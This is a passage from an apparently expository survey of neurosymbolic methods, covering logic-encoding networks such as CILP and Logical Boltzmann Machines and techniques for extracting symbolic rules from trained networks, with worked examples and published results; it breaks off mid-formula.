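In CILP, activations lie between −1 and 1. An atom is true if its activation is above a threshold T, false if it is below −T, and unknown in between. As training adjusts the weights, a conclusion can gradually change from true to unknown before it becomes false.

The designers may want training to remove a rule. Background knowledge is often partial or mistaken, and Garcez and Odense expect training to revise it. They hope that learning will preserve rules that are relevant and useful for the data, but say that nothing guarantees this mathematically. Training on the false-alarm log could remove a useful rule, because the fire button matters in rare events, which a log is likely to omit.

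### Energy and conflicting rules

CILP applies rules only from conditions to conclusion. Reasoning backwards, for example from a silent siren to the absence of smoke, requires a network whose connections work equally in both directions.

In a Hopfield network, two connected neurons influence each other with the same weight, no neuron connects to itself, and the neurons update one at a time. Each state has a number called its energy, which an update never raises. The network therefore settles in a local minimum, a state where switching any single neuron would not lower the energy. This may not be the global minimum, the state with the lowest energy.

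In 1995 Pinkas showed that the energy function of every Hopfield network corresponds to the penalties of some knowledge base in penalty logic, and vice versa. Penalty logic attaches a confidence value to every sentence. An interpretation's penalty is the total confidence of the sentences it violates, and the interpretations with the smallest penalty count as the logical models. Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that a Hopfield network is a semantic encoding of a penalty logic knowledge base if the network always reaches a global minimum of its energy, which real networks often fail to do.

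Penalties let a network handle conflicting rules. A standard example has four sentences, each with a penalty for violating it: Nixon is a Republican (1000), Nixon is a Quaker (1000), Republicans tend not to be pacifists (10), and Quakers tend to be pacifists (10). In classical logic, treating all four as strict rules about Nixon gives a contradiction, from which everything follows. In penalty logic, calling Nixon a pacifist or a non-pacifist incurs a penalty of 10 either way, while denying that he is a Republican or denying that he is a Quaker incurs a penalty of 1000. The knowledge base therefore still implies that he is both a Republican and a Quaker, but leaves open whether he is a pacifist. If the penalty for the Quaker rule were raised to 11, it would imply that he is a pacifist.

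### The Logical Boltzmann Machine

A restricted Boltzmann machine has a visible layer and a hidden layer, with connections only between the layers. A neuron is more likely to switch on when its total input is higher, and states with lower energy are more probable. If the visible neurons have no biases, the energy is minus the sum of the total inputs to the hidden neurons that are on. For given visible values, the energy is therefore lowest when exactly the hidden neurons with positive total input are on.

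*Logical Boltzmann Machines* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) shows how to build a Boltzmann machine from any formula of propositional logic. The formula must first be written as conjunctions joined by "or", such as "(x and not y) or (y and z)". The machine's visible neurons stand for the atoms, and each conjunction gets its own hidden neuron.

The conjunctions must also be arranged so that no assignment of truth values makes more than one of them true. In the formula "A or B", for example, the conjunctions are just A and B. If each lowered the energy by 0.5, an assignment with both true would reach −1, while one with only A true would reach −0.5. The machine would favour making both true, although both assignments satisfy the formula equally. Rewriting it as "A or (B and not A)" solves the problem, because the two parts can never be true together. Tran and d'Avila Garcez call this a strict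 disjunctive normal form, and every propositional formula has one.

Each conjunction then adds one term to the energy:

−h × (plain atoms that are true − negated atoms that are true − number of plain atoms + ε)

Here h is the hidden neuron, with value 0 or 1, and ε is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. Apart from ε, the bracket is the same sum that a rule neuron computed in the simplified version of CILP. With ε = 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 if the conjunction is true, so switching h on lowers the energy by 0.5. If even one atom has the wrong value, the bracket is −0.5 or less, so the energy is lower with h off. Since at most one conjunction can be true, this proves the theorem that every assignment that satisfies the formula has a lowest energy of −0.5 and every other assignment has a lowest energy of 0.

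The number of conjunctions needed for the rewriting varies widely. An if-then rule with three conditions is true in 15 of the 16 rows of its truth table, but four conjunctions are enough for it, while the sentence "an odd number of these 20 atoms are true" needs 524,288. Many problems already come as a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause joins atoms or negated atoms with "or". Tran and colleagues rewrite each clause separately and add up the energies, which keeps the network to a manageable size. A solution then has to lower the energy by 0.5 for every clause.

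### A worked example with eight assignments

The formula "(x xor y) iff z" means that z is true exactly when one of x and y is true and the other false. Four assignments satisfy it, so its strict form has four conjunctions:

(¬x ∧ ¬y ∧ ¬z) ∨ (x ∧ y ∧ ¬z) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y ∧ z) ∨ (¬x ∧ y ∧ z)

With ε = 0.5, the theorem gives this energy function:

E = −h₁(−x − y − z + 0.5) − h₂(x + y − z − 1.5) − h₃(x − y + z − 1.5) − h₄(−x + y + z − 1.5)

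Tran and colleagues' printed version repeats the h₂ bracket for h₃. This must be a misprint, because it conflicts with their theorem and their table of energies. The table below uses the corrected term and gives the value of each bracket.

| x, y, z | Formula | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | true | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | false | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
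| 0, 1, 0 | false | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | true | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | false | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | true | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | true | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | false | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In each true row exactly one bracket is positive, and in the false rows none is.

Anyone who has the weights can reverse the construction. The hidden neuron h₃ has weight 1 to x, −1 to y and 1 to z, so it stands for "x and not y and z". A weight of 0 would mean that the atom does not occur in the conjunction. Penalty logic cannot translate this formula into a network as directly, because its penalty function contains the product xyz, which involves three neurons at once, while a connection joins only two. Removing the product takes several rounds of adding neurons, and it is much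 harder to see what those neurons stand for.

### Asking the machine a question

To query the machine, we fix the atoms we know and let it lower its energy by changing the others. With x at 1 and y at 0, the energy is 0 if z is 0 and −0.5 if z is 1, so z is true. Inference works in any direction. For example, with x and z both fixed at 1, the energy is lowest when y is 0.

When there are only a few free atoms, a computer can calculate the energy of every combination of their values and sort the results. For larger problems, Tran and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. It starts with random values for the free atoms, then repeatedly draws new values for the hidden neurons and the free atoms in turn, each from their own probabilities.

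The sampler relies heavily on chance to find an assignment that satisfies the formula. Suppose that x is fixed at 1, y is fixed at 0, and z starts at 0. All four brackets are negative, so the hidden neurons will probably be off. If they are all off, z receives no input and is equally likely to become 0 or 1. If it becomes 1, the bracket for h₃ rises to 0.5, h₃ will probably switch on, and its weight then helps to keep z at 1. This takes moments with one free atom, but with many, the sampler may run for a long time before it finds a satisfying assignment.

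Finding a satisfying assignment also doesn't prove that a statement follows from the knowledge base. Under classical logic, the alarm's knowledge base entails the siren but neither entails nor rules out the button press. A single sample with both the siren and the button on shows only that both are compatible with the knowledge base. Proving that the siren follows requires fixing the siren at 0 and showing that no assignment reaches the lowest energy that a satisfied knowledge base would have. Checking every combination can prove this for small problems, but sampling can't, because it may miss a solution that exists.

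### How well the search works

Tran and d'Avila Garcez tested the search on formulas that require every atom in one group and at least one atom in another to be true. With 20 atoms in the first group and 10 in the second, there are about a billion possible assignments, of which 1,023 satisfy the formula. The machine found all of them after about 7.5 million samples, or 0.75% of the possibilities, in about 68 seconds. Every assignment it accepted was correct, as the theorem implies.

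These formulas are easy in that a person can see at once that the first 20 atoms must be true, along with at least one of the other ten. The percentages also make the method look more efficient than it is on larger problems. With 30 atoms in the first group, the share fell to 0.37%, but 0.37% of about a trillion possibilities is still about 4 billion samples.

Random satisfiability problems, a standard test for programs that search for satisfying assignments, were harder. Tran and colleagues report that Gibbs sampling solved problems with fewer than 40 atoms but often got stuck in local minima on larger ones. They concluded that a formula was probably unsatisfiable if the energy had not fallen after 1,000 steps. Methods that follow the slope of a smoothed version of the energy tended to get stuck on problems with more than 20 atoms. Global optimisers, which combine random jumps with local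 search, handled up to 100 atoms. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary symbolic solvers do far better, and that the best programs for a related problem, satisfying as many clauses as possible, handle millions of atoms and clauses.

The machine came closer on that related problem. Given 300 seconds for each of six instances with 1,260 clauses, it satisfied 1,079 clauses on average, against 1,089 for Loandra, a leading symbolic solver that did better on five of the six. The theorem establishes which states have the lowest energy but does not guarantee that a search will reach them.

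### Learning from rules and data

Boltzmann machines are attractive because the same network can reason and learn, so Tran and d'Avila Garcez also tested theirs on seven datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a molecule causes mutations, judging chess endgames, and comparing candidate drugs for Alzheimer's disease. They built each initial network from 2.5% or 10% of the available clauses, depending on the dataset, then added 50 hidden neurons with random weights and trained the whole network.

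They compared it with Aleph, which learns rules symbolically; CILP++, a successor to CILP; and a plain restricted Boltzmann machine with 100 hidden neurons and no built-in rules. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Aleph | CILP++ | Plain Boltzmann machine | Logical Boltzmann Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 80.85 | 91.70 | 95.55 | 96.28 |
| Chess endgame | 99.60 | 98.42 | 99.70 | 99.80 |
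| University records | 84.91 | 70.01 | 89.14 | 89.43 |
| Alzheimer's: amine | 78.71 | 78.99 | 79.13 | 78.25 |
| Alzheimer's: acetyl | 69.46 | 65.47 | 62.93 | 66.82 |
| Alzheimer's: memory | 68.57 | 60.44 | 68.54 | 71.84 |
| Alzheimer's: toxicity | 80.50 | 81.73 | 82.71 | 84.95 |

The Logical Boltzmann Machine was the most accurate on five of the seven datasets. On three of those five, it led the machine without rules by less than one percentage point, and the 95% confidence intervals that Tran and colleagues later published for the two machines overlap. Its gains were clearer on the memory and toxicity datasets, at 3.30 and 2.24 points. The rules also improved accuracy on the acetyl data by nearly four points, though Aleph was more accurate still. On the amine data, the machine without rules was slightly ahead.

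These scores are evidence about whether rules are a useful starting point, but they do not show whether the trained networks still followed the rules. Training could change every weight, and neither paper reports which of the inserted clauses the networks still satisfied afterwards.

### What remains true after training

The theorem about the Logical Boltzmann Machine, like the one about CILP, applies to the network as built, before training. Suppose training lowers the weight between x and h₃ in the xor example from 1 to 0.4. For the assignment 1, 0, 1, the bracket for h₃ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.1, so h₃ no longer lowers the energy. The machine now gives this correct assignment the same lowest energy as the four incorrect ones. If x and y are fixed at 1 and 0, it no longer favours z = 1 over z = 0.

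One way to preserve the guarantee is to keep the logical part fixed and let the rest of the system learn. Tran and colleagues placed a Logical Boltzmann Machine on top of networks that process images. Under its single rule, if the types of two objects are known, the first object is part of the second exactly when things of the first type are normally part of things of the second, as screens are of televisions. Training used the machine's conclusions to adjust the networks below. The system scored 0.828 for recognising object types and 0.645 for parts, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.800 and 0.598 for Logic Tensor Networks. The theorem still holds for the logical layer as long as its weights don't change, but it doesn't guarantee that the truth values the layer receives are correct. If an image network mistakes a window for a screen, the layer's inference will be valid but start from a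 false premise.

For some classes of network, a different kind of theorem still applies after training because it holds for any weights. In Pinkas's result, for example, training a Hopfield network changes its energy function, but the new function still corresponds to some knowledge base in penalty logic. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove a similar equivalence between loop-free networks of on-off neurons with positive weights and loop-free logic programs without negation. The original alarm network belongs to this class. When its weights fell from 1 to 0.6, it still carried out logical inference, but its logic program changed from "C if A; C if B" to "C if A and B".

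Garcez and Odense list two further equivalences for more recent designs. One links a type of graph neural network, which processes objects and the connections between them, to first-order logic with two variables and the ability to count. The other links transformers, the networks behind language models, to first-order logic extended with a way to say "for most". Such an equivalence means that every network in the class has a matching knowledge base, so it is reasonable to look for one in a trained network. But Garcez and Odense warn that proving this doesn't necessarily provide a method for translating a particular network into its knowledge base.

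## Extracting rules from a network's weights or from its answers

Decompositional methods extract a trained network's knowledge base from its weights. They write a rule for each neuron and then chain the rules together from input to output. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, feed it inputs, and look for rules that would give the same answers. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) also lists eclectic methods, which do some of both. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 132 extraction methods, counting any that produce statements in a language both people and computers can interpret.

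### Counting rules from weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, developed a decompositional method for KBANN, the system that turns if-then rules into network connections. They assume that every neuron is almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training has not changed what each neuron stands for. The second assumption lets them reuse the names in the original rules. They found that neurons usually kept their meanings in their networks, but cite earlier work suggesting that this assumption may not hold in general.

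A neuron with weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1 from the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ switches on when its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold of 3.5. What Towell and Shavlik call the subset method lists the smallest sets of inputs that are enough to switch it on, which are "x₁ and x₂", "x₁ and x₃", and "x₂ and x₃". These three rules are correct, but they obscure the pattern that any two of the first three inputs are enough. The list can also become very long. A neuron that needs any 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs has 184,756 such rules.

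Towell and Shavlik look instead for M-of-N rules, which are satisfied when at least M of N conditions hold. An ordinary "and" is the case where M equals N, and an "or" is the case where M is 1. Their procedure has six steps, applied here to the example.

1. Group links with similar weights, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other. The weights 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 form one group, and 0.1 stays on its own.
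2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 0.1.
3. Drop groups that never matter. The large group can contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6, and adding 0.1 never takes the total past 3.5, so x₄ goes.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, to repair any damage from the earlier steps. There is none here.
5. Write the neuron as a rule: it is on if 2.0 times the number of active inputs among x₁, x₂ and x₃ exceeds 3.5.
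6. Simplify this to "at least 2 of x₁, x₂, x₃".

The rule agrees with the neuron on all 16 possible inputs. If the threshold were 3.95, the procedure would still return "at least 2 of 3", but the rule would be wrong for one of the 16. With only x₂ and x₃ on, the total would be 3.9 and the neuron would stay off, but averaging raises that total to 4.0. The weak input x₄ would also matter, because it could lift the total from 3.9 to 4.0.

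Step 3 also includes a heuristic that can do more harm. It runs the training examples with each group's contribution removed in turn, and drops the group if removing it never changes whether the receiving neuron is on. If nobody presses the fire button in the training data, this test would drop the button from the rules, even if the network still responds to it.

Grouping keeps the search manageable. Alexander and Mozer (1995), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, calculated that a neuron with 10 inputs has 393,660 possible counting rules and one with 20 has over 46 billion, so any practical method has to use the weights to narrow them down. When several groups remain, one neuron can produce several rules. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a neuron switches on if 5.1 times the number of true conditions in a group of four, plus 3.5 times the number in a group of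 three, exceeds 10. This simplifies to three rules: two from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. If simplifying would take more than five rules, the procedure keeps the weighted sum.

### What the DNA networks had learned

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The data were 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides, half of which contained a promoter. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps and DNA that it cuts out when making a protein, in 1,000 sequences. For both problems, KBANN started with rules from the biological literature.

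The M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 99% of the promoter examples and 93% of the splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the subset method. They were also far fewer than the subset method's rules, which averaged 322 for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. For one promoter network with about 3,000 links, Towell and Shavlik print a complete set of nine M-of-N rules. They call the rules "somewhat murky", because several contain weighted sums, but much easier to follow than the network.

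The extracted rules also showed how training had changed the original knowledge. The textbook rules required every listed nucleotide to match and so recognised none of the 53 promoters. The extracted rules allow partial matches, and one needs only three of five listed nucleotides. The network had also learned to ignore the rules about "conformation", the twist of the DNA helix. Two symbolic learning programs also made little or no use of these rules, which suggests that the result reflects the DNA rather than a quirk of one network.

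These fidelity figures have two weaknesses. Towell and Shavlik measured them on the networks' training examples, and the rules rarely repeated the networks' mistakes. When the network was wrong, the rules gave the same answer in only 31% of splice-junction cases and 10% of promoter cases. Overall fidelity could still be high because the networks made few mistakes on these examples (the published figures imply about 3% for splice junctions).

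On new splice junctions, the extracted rules were slightly more accurate than the network. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to reduced overfitting, since extraction removes small weights that had adapted to chance patterns in the training data. This is useful to a biologist who wants good rules for DNA, but it makes the rules a less faithful explanation of the network, because those small weights still influence what the network does.

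### Testing some inputs and inferring the rest

In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) wanted rules that were provably true of the network. Checking every input would achieve this, but they reduced the work by putting the inputs in a partial order.

All the weights in the four-input example are positive, so switching on another input can only raise the total. If a test shows that x₂ and x₃ alone switch the neuron on, then the three other patterns that include both also switch it on and don't need testing. If x₁ and x₄ together leave the neuron off, so does either one alone, and so does having no active inputs. Six well-chosen tests are enough to determine the neuron's output for all 16 patterns. Replacing an input that has a negative weight with its negation makes the weight positive. For example, "no maintenance work" raises the siren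 neuron's total, as smoke does.

In a whole network, this reasoning works if each input pushes the output in only one direction. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay proved that the extraction is sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular. In other networks, the same input may raise the output through one hidden neuron and lower it through another. Garcez and colleagues therefore divide such a network into regular parts, extract rules from each part, and combine the rules. In an earlier report on the method, D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) state that the extraction is then still sound but no longer complete.

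A cautious combination can lose rules. Suppose an output neuron switches on when two hidden neurons together send it at least 1, and each sends a value from 0 to 1. To be safe, an extraction method might count a hidden neuron as on only if its value is at least 0.8, and otherwise treat it as sending nothing. Every rule derived this way is correct, but none covers an input that sets both hidden neurons to 0.6, which also switches on the output because the total is 1.2.

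Even when the ordering rules out most tests, the search in a regular network can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For the neuron that needs any 10 of 20 inputs, each pattern with exactly 10 active inputs has to be tested, because every smaller pattern inside it leaves the neuron off and so cannot show that it switches the neuron on. Each pattern with nine active inputs also has to be tested, because every larger pattern containing it switches the neuron on and so cannot show that it leaves the neuron off. That makes 352,716 tests, about a third of the million or so patterns. A neuron that needs 20 of 40 inputs requires about 269 billion.

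Validity interval analysis, which Thrun introduced in the 1990s, can check a rule without enumerating inputs. To check that x₁ and x₂ are enough to switch on the example neuron, we let x₃ and x₄ take any value from 0 to 1. The total is then between 4.0 and 6.1, which is always above 3.5, so the rule holds for every input it covers. In larger networks, the method passes such ranges from layer to layer. If the calculation ignores how neurons vary together, the ranges become wider than necessary and a true rule may fail the check. We also need a separate way to choose which rules to check.

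### Building a tree from questions

TREPAN, described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treats extraction as a learning problem and uses the network's answers rather than its weights. It first replaces the training examples' labels with the network's answers, then grows a decision tree to predict them.

Programs that learn decision trees directly from data run short of examples as the tree grows, because each branch receives only some of them. TREPAN can generate more examples. For a branch reached only when there is smoke, it creates inputs with smoke, sets the other features at random, and uses the network to classify them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split.

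To choose a split, TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. With each addition, the number of conditions that must hold either stays the same or rises by one. For the four-input neuron, it could start with x₁, move to "2 of x₁, x₂", and then to "2 of x₁, x₂, x₃". TREPAN would then reach the same rule as the M-of-N procedure without using the network's weights.

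The method then scores each branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network, and extends the highest-scoring branch next. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and is wrong on 10% of them scores 0.04, so the method extends it before one that receives 5% and is wrong on half, which scores 0.025. A branch stops growing once TREPAN estimates with high confidence that nearly all inputs reaching it get the same answer. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes (the points where the tree splits).

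TREPAN was tested on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), identifying promoters (468 sequences), identifying protein-coding regions of DNA (20,000 examples) and predicting the party of US members of Congress from their votes (435 members). C4.5 is a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Nodes: TREPAN | Nodes: C4.5 |
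|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congress votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The extracted trees were smaller than C4.5's and more accurate on all four datasets, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. So even someone who only wants a tree may do better to train a network first and extract the tree from it.

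The trees varied more in how well they described the networks. Unlike Towell and Shavlik, Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on examples held back from training. The promoter tree matched the correct answers (87.6%) more often than it matched the network's answers (85.7%). Since each task has two possible answers, we can work out how many of the network's mistakes a tree repeated. On promoters, the network was wrong in 9.4% of cases and the tree in 12.4%. They disagreed in 14.3% of cases, and exactly one of them was wrong in each of these. Subtracting 14.3% from the sum of the two error rates leaves 7.5%, which counts every shared mistake twice, so both were wrong in about 3.7% of cases. The tree therefore repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives 58% for protein coding, 83% for votes and 90% for heart disease.

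TREPAN's made-up inputs can also mislead it. It draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution in the training data, so it ignores correlations between features. In the voting data, it may generate a member of Congress who votes with one party on half the issues and with the other on the rest. The network still classifies this member, so TREPAN may use some of its few nodes to describe how the network treats voting records that rarely occur.

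As Craven and Shavlik point out, TREPAN does not require a particular network architecture or training method. The M-of-N method is much more closely tied to KBANN, whose neurons start with names and whose weights tend to fall into groups. Later researchers have applied both approaches to networks with many layers.

### Networks that can be read as formulas

Another option is to train the network so that rules can later be extracted without approximation. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) does this with Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic in which "x and y" has the value x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. "x or y" has the value x + y, up to a maximum of 1, and "not x" has the value 1 − x. Each neuron adds its weighted inputs and bias, then limits the result to the range 0 to 1.

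If all the weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the bias is the right whole number, such a neuron computes a logical connective exactly. Inputs with weight 1 count as plain conditions and those with weight −1 as negated ones. The neuron is an "and" if its bias is 1 minus the number of plain conditions, and an "or" if its bias equals the number of negated conditions. A siren neuron with weight 1 from smoke, −1 from maintenance work and a bias of 0 computes "smoke and no maintenance work". With smoke at 0.9 and maintenance at 0.2, the neuron (0.9 − 0.2) and the formula (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) both give 0.7.

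Ordinary training produces weights such as 0.6 or −0.27, so Leandro compares three ways of pushing them towards whole numbers, a process called crystallisation.

Straight-through estimation stores a normal weight but computes with a rounded one. A stored weight of 0.6 acts as 1, and any weight between −⅓ and ⅓ acts as 0. Training adjusts the stored weight as if it had not been rounded.

Proximal regularisation adds two penalties to the loss. One is w²(1 − w²) for each weight w, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and highest at about ±0.71. The other grows with the size of the weight, which pulls the weight towards 0.

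The remaining method is Levenberg–Marquardt, a fast training algorithm for small networks, combined with a function that nudges weights towards whole numbers, though they do not always get there. Leandro raises the success rate with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The neurons that do the adding have two weights fixed at 1, so a bias of −1 is enough to make them an "and", and a bias of 0 an "or". On the heart disease data, nine of ten networks crystallised with these connections and none of ten did without them.

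The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs. The MONK datasets are artificial tasks about 432 figures that differ in features such as body shape and jacket colour.

| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt | Runs that crystallised | Straight-through | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 6 of 10 | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 9 of 10 | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 7 of 10 | 60.0% | 55.8% |
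| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 7 of 10 | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 10 of 10 | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 0 of 10 | 57.2% | 63.2% |

The other two methods crystallised in every run because they end by rounding. But on five of the six datasets, the proximal method produced networks that had the same output for every input, because the penalty on large weights had removed the useful weights.

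Leandro doesn't compare these networks with unrestricted ones, but older results suggest that the restriction greatly reduces accuracy. Towell and Shavlik cite a 1991 comparison of about 25 learning algorithms on the MONK problems. With the same numbers of training examples, those algorithms averaged 88.8% on MONK-1 and 76.3% on MONK-2. The best averages for the restricted networks are 60.0% and 70.4%. Always giving the more common answer on MONK-2 would score 67.1%.

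Individual runs can do much better. One run on MONK-3 took six iterations to produce a network that means "not (one particular body shape or one particular jacket colour)" and was 97.2% accurate. This was the only formula in the experiments that Leandro could read off without approximation. A proximal run on the heart data gave a formula that used five of the 22 input features and was 85% accurate. It diagnoses disease unless the patient has no blocked vessels and also has either low blood pressure with a normal exercise trace, or a high maximum heart rate with a chest pain category other than "asymptomatic". A doctor can check this formula line by line, but it isn't a typical result, since the ten proximal runs in the table all scored exactly 60.0%.

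### Neurons that fit no connective

Extracting a formula from a network's weights can fail in two ways. The weights may not settle near whole numbers, as in all ten Levenberg–Marquardt runs on the breast cancer data, so no formula can be read from them. Or they may settle into a combination that is neither an "and" nor an "or".

The four-input neuron from the start of this section belongs to the second group. Its closest counterpart here has weights 1, 1, 1 and 0. It would be an "and" with a bias of −2 and an "or" with a bias of 0, but "at least two of three" needs a bias of −1. *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics* (Leandro, 2018) discusses a neuron of the same kind, with one input negated. It proposes splitting the neuron into a chain of two-input neurons, trying the different ways to split it, and keeping the formula that comes closest. For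 this neuron, each candidate is wrong on one of the eight combinations of true and false inputs.

Łukasiewicz logic can express such neurons, although Leandro concluded in 2018 that it could not. The formula "(x₁ and x₂) or ((x₁ or x₂) and x₃)" matches the "two of three" neuron exactly, including for values between 0 and 1. The splitting procedure misses this longer formula because it uses each input only once, and the formula needs x₁ and x₂ twice. The 2026 paper cites a theorem that guarantees an exact formula for every continuous function made of linear pieces with whole-number coefficients, which includes these neurons.

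### Fidelity against size

Writing out the whole network as rules gives perfect fidelity, but the rules would be as hard to read as the network. Towell and Shavlik say that unless the rules copy each neuron and its links exactly, there is no way to limit the kinds of differences that will appear between the rules and a network of reasonable complexity.

How faithful a short rule set can be depends on the language of the rules. For the DNA networks, M-of-N rules were both fewer and more faithful than subset rules, because the networks had learned to count matches. In the second MONK problem, an extreme case, the concept "exactly two of these six conditions" takes 15 ordinary rules with six conditions each, or a single rule that requires at least two of the conditions and not at least three.

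Background knowledge can shorten rules too. *Propositional Rule Extraction* gives an example with the rules "p₁ and q imply r" and "p₂ and q imply r". If we know that p₁ and p₂ are both kinds of p, a single rule, "p and q imply r", can replace both. This is safe as long as p₁ and p₂ are the only ways for p to be true in the network's inputs.

Size is hard to define because counting nodes and counting conditions can rank two trees differently. TREPAN's heart disease tree has fewer nodes than C4.5's (11.8 against 17.5), but its splits contain more conditions in total (20.8 against 17.5). Neither count measures whether people find one long counting rule easier than several short ones.

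Some users care more about a small rule set than a faithful one. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules to run in place of a network on small, low-power chips. The rules need up to 89% fewer of the chip's arithmetic units and are 1.5 percentage points less accurate. But the system first trains a smaller network to imitate the original and extracts the rules from that one, so either step can introduce differences from the original.

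When a short rule set is meant to explain a network, it matters which behaviour the rules leave out. TREPAN postpones branches that few inputs reach, however badly the tree describes them, and it may reach its size limit before returning to them. Methods that extract rules from weights tend to miss the combined effect of many weak inputs. Suppose the example neuron had 30 inputs with weight 0.1 instead of only one such input. Any one strong input plus 16 weak ones would then give at least 3.5, and usually more, so the neuron could switch on without a second strong input. If that never happened in the training data, the M-of-N procedure could discard all 30 weak inputs and still produce the rule "at least 2 of 3" with perfect fidelity on those data.

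## Extracting rules from deep vision networks and transformers

Researchers developed most of the methods above for networks with few layers and named inputs, such as smoke or a nucleotide. Deep networks have many hidden layers, and vision networks take pixels as input. A black-box method can still query such a network, but a decision tree that tests single pixels is of little use to a reader. Readable rules have to refer to something inside the network that represents an object, such as a bed or a bathtub.

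### Why depth makes extraction harder

Most of the vision networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing how well the image matches the filter at each position. Later layers apply more filters to these maps, and the last layers combine the results into a score for each class.

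Individual neurons in a deep network often have no meaning of their own. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that smoke adds (1, 0) to their activations, a siren adds (−0.5, 0.87) and unlocked doors add (−0.5, −0.87). If only the siren sounds, the second neuron is at 0.87. If the doors are also unlocked, their contributions cancel and the second neuron is at 0, the same as when the siren is silent and the doors are locked. So no rule about the second neuron alone can reliably detect the siren. A rule about both neurons can distinguish the last two cases, because the first neuron is at −1 when the siren sounds and the doors are unlocked, and at 0 when neither is true. But it can't distinguish all three events happening at once from none happening, because both neurons are at 0 in either case.

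A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few of the concepts occur together. This is called superposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of attempts to reconstruct the algorithms inside networks, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) treat superposition as the field's deepest obstacle, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

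The rules also get longer and less accurate as they cover more layers. If each neuron's rule has five conditions, and each condition refers to a neuron with its own five-condition rule, a description spanning four layers has 625 conditions. Accuracy falls because small errors add up from layer to layer. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, wrote logic programs for several layers of a CNN and found that chaining the layers together lost information.

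### Searching one layer at a time

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and Garcez avoid this accumulation of errors by describing each layer with a separate set of rules. The network computes each layer's inputs, so any errors come from that layer's rules alone. However, the combined rules do not explain how the network gets from pixels to an answer.

The method extracts M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to hold. To turn a neuron's activation into "on" or "off", it chooses the cut-off that gives the most information about the network's final answer. It then chooses a cut-off for each input neuron that gives the most information about whether the neuron being explained is on. If an input has a negative weight, the rule's condition is that the input is off rather than on. A convolutional filter has one neuron for every position in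 the image, and the method explains only the neuron whose cut-off is most informative.

The search sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only M-of-N rules about the first N inputs. A neuron with 128 inputs has 8,256 candidate rules, plus the trivial ones "always on" and "always off". These candidates are guaranteed to include the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can take every combination of values, but they may miss it if some inputs are strongly correlated.

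Each candidate gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

L = E + βC

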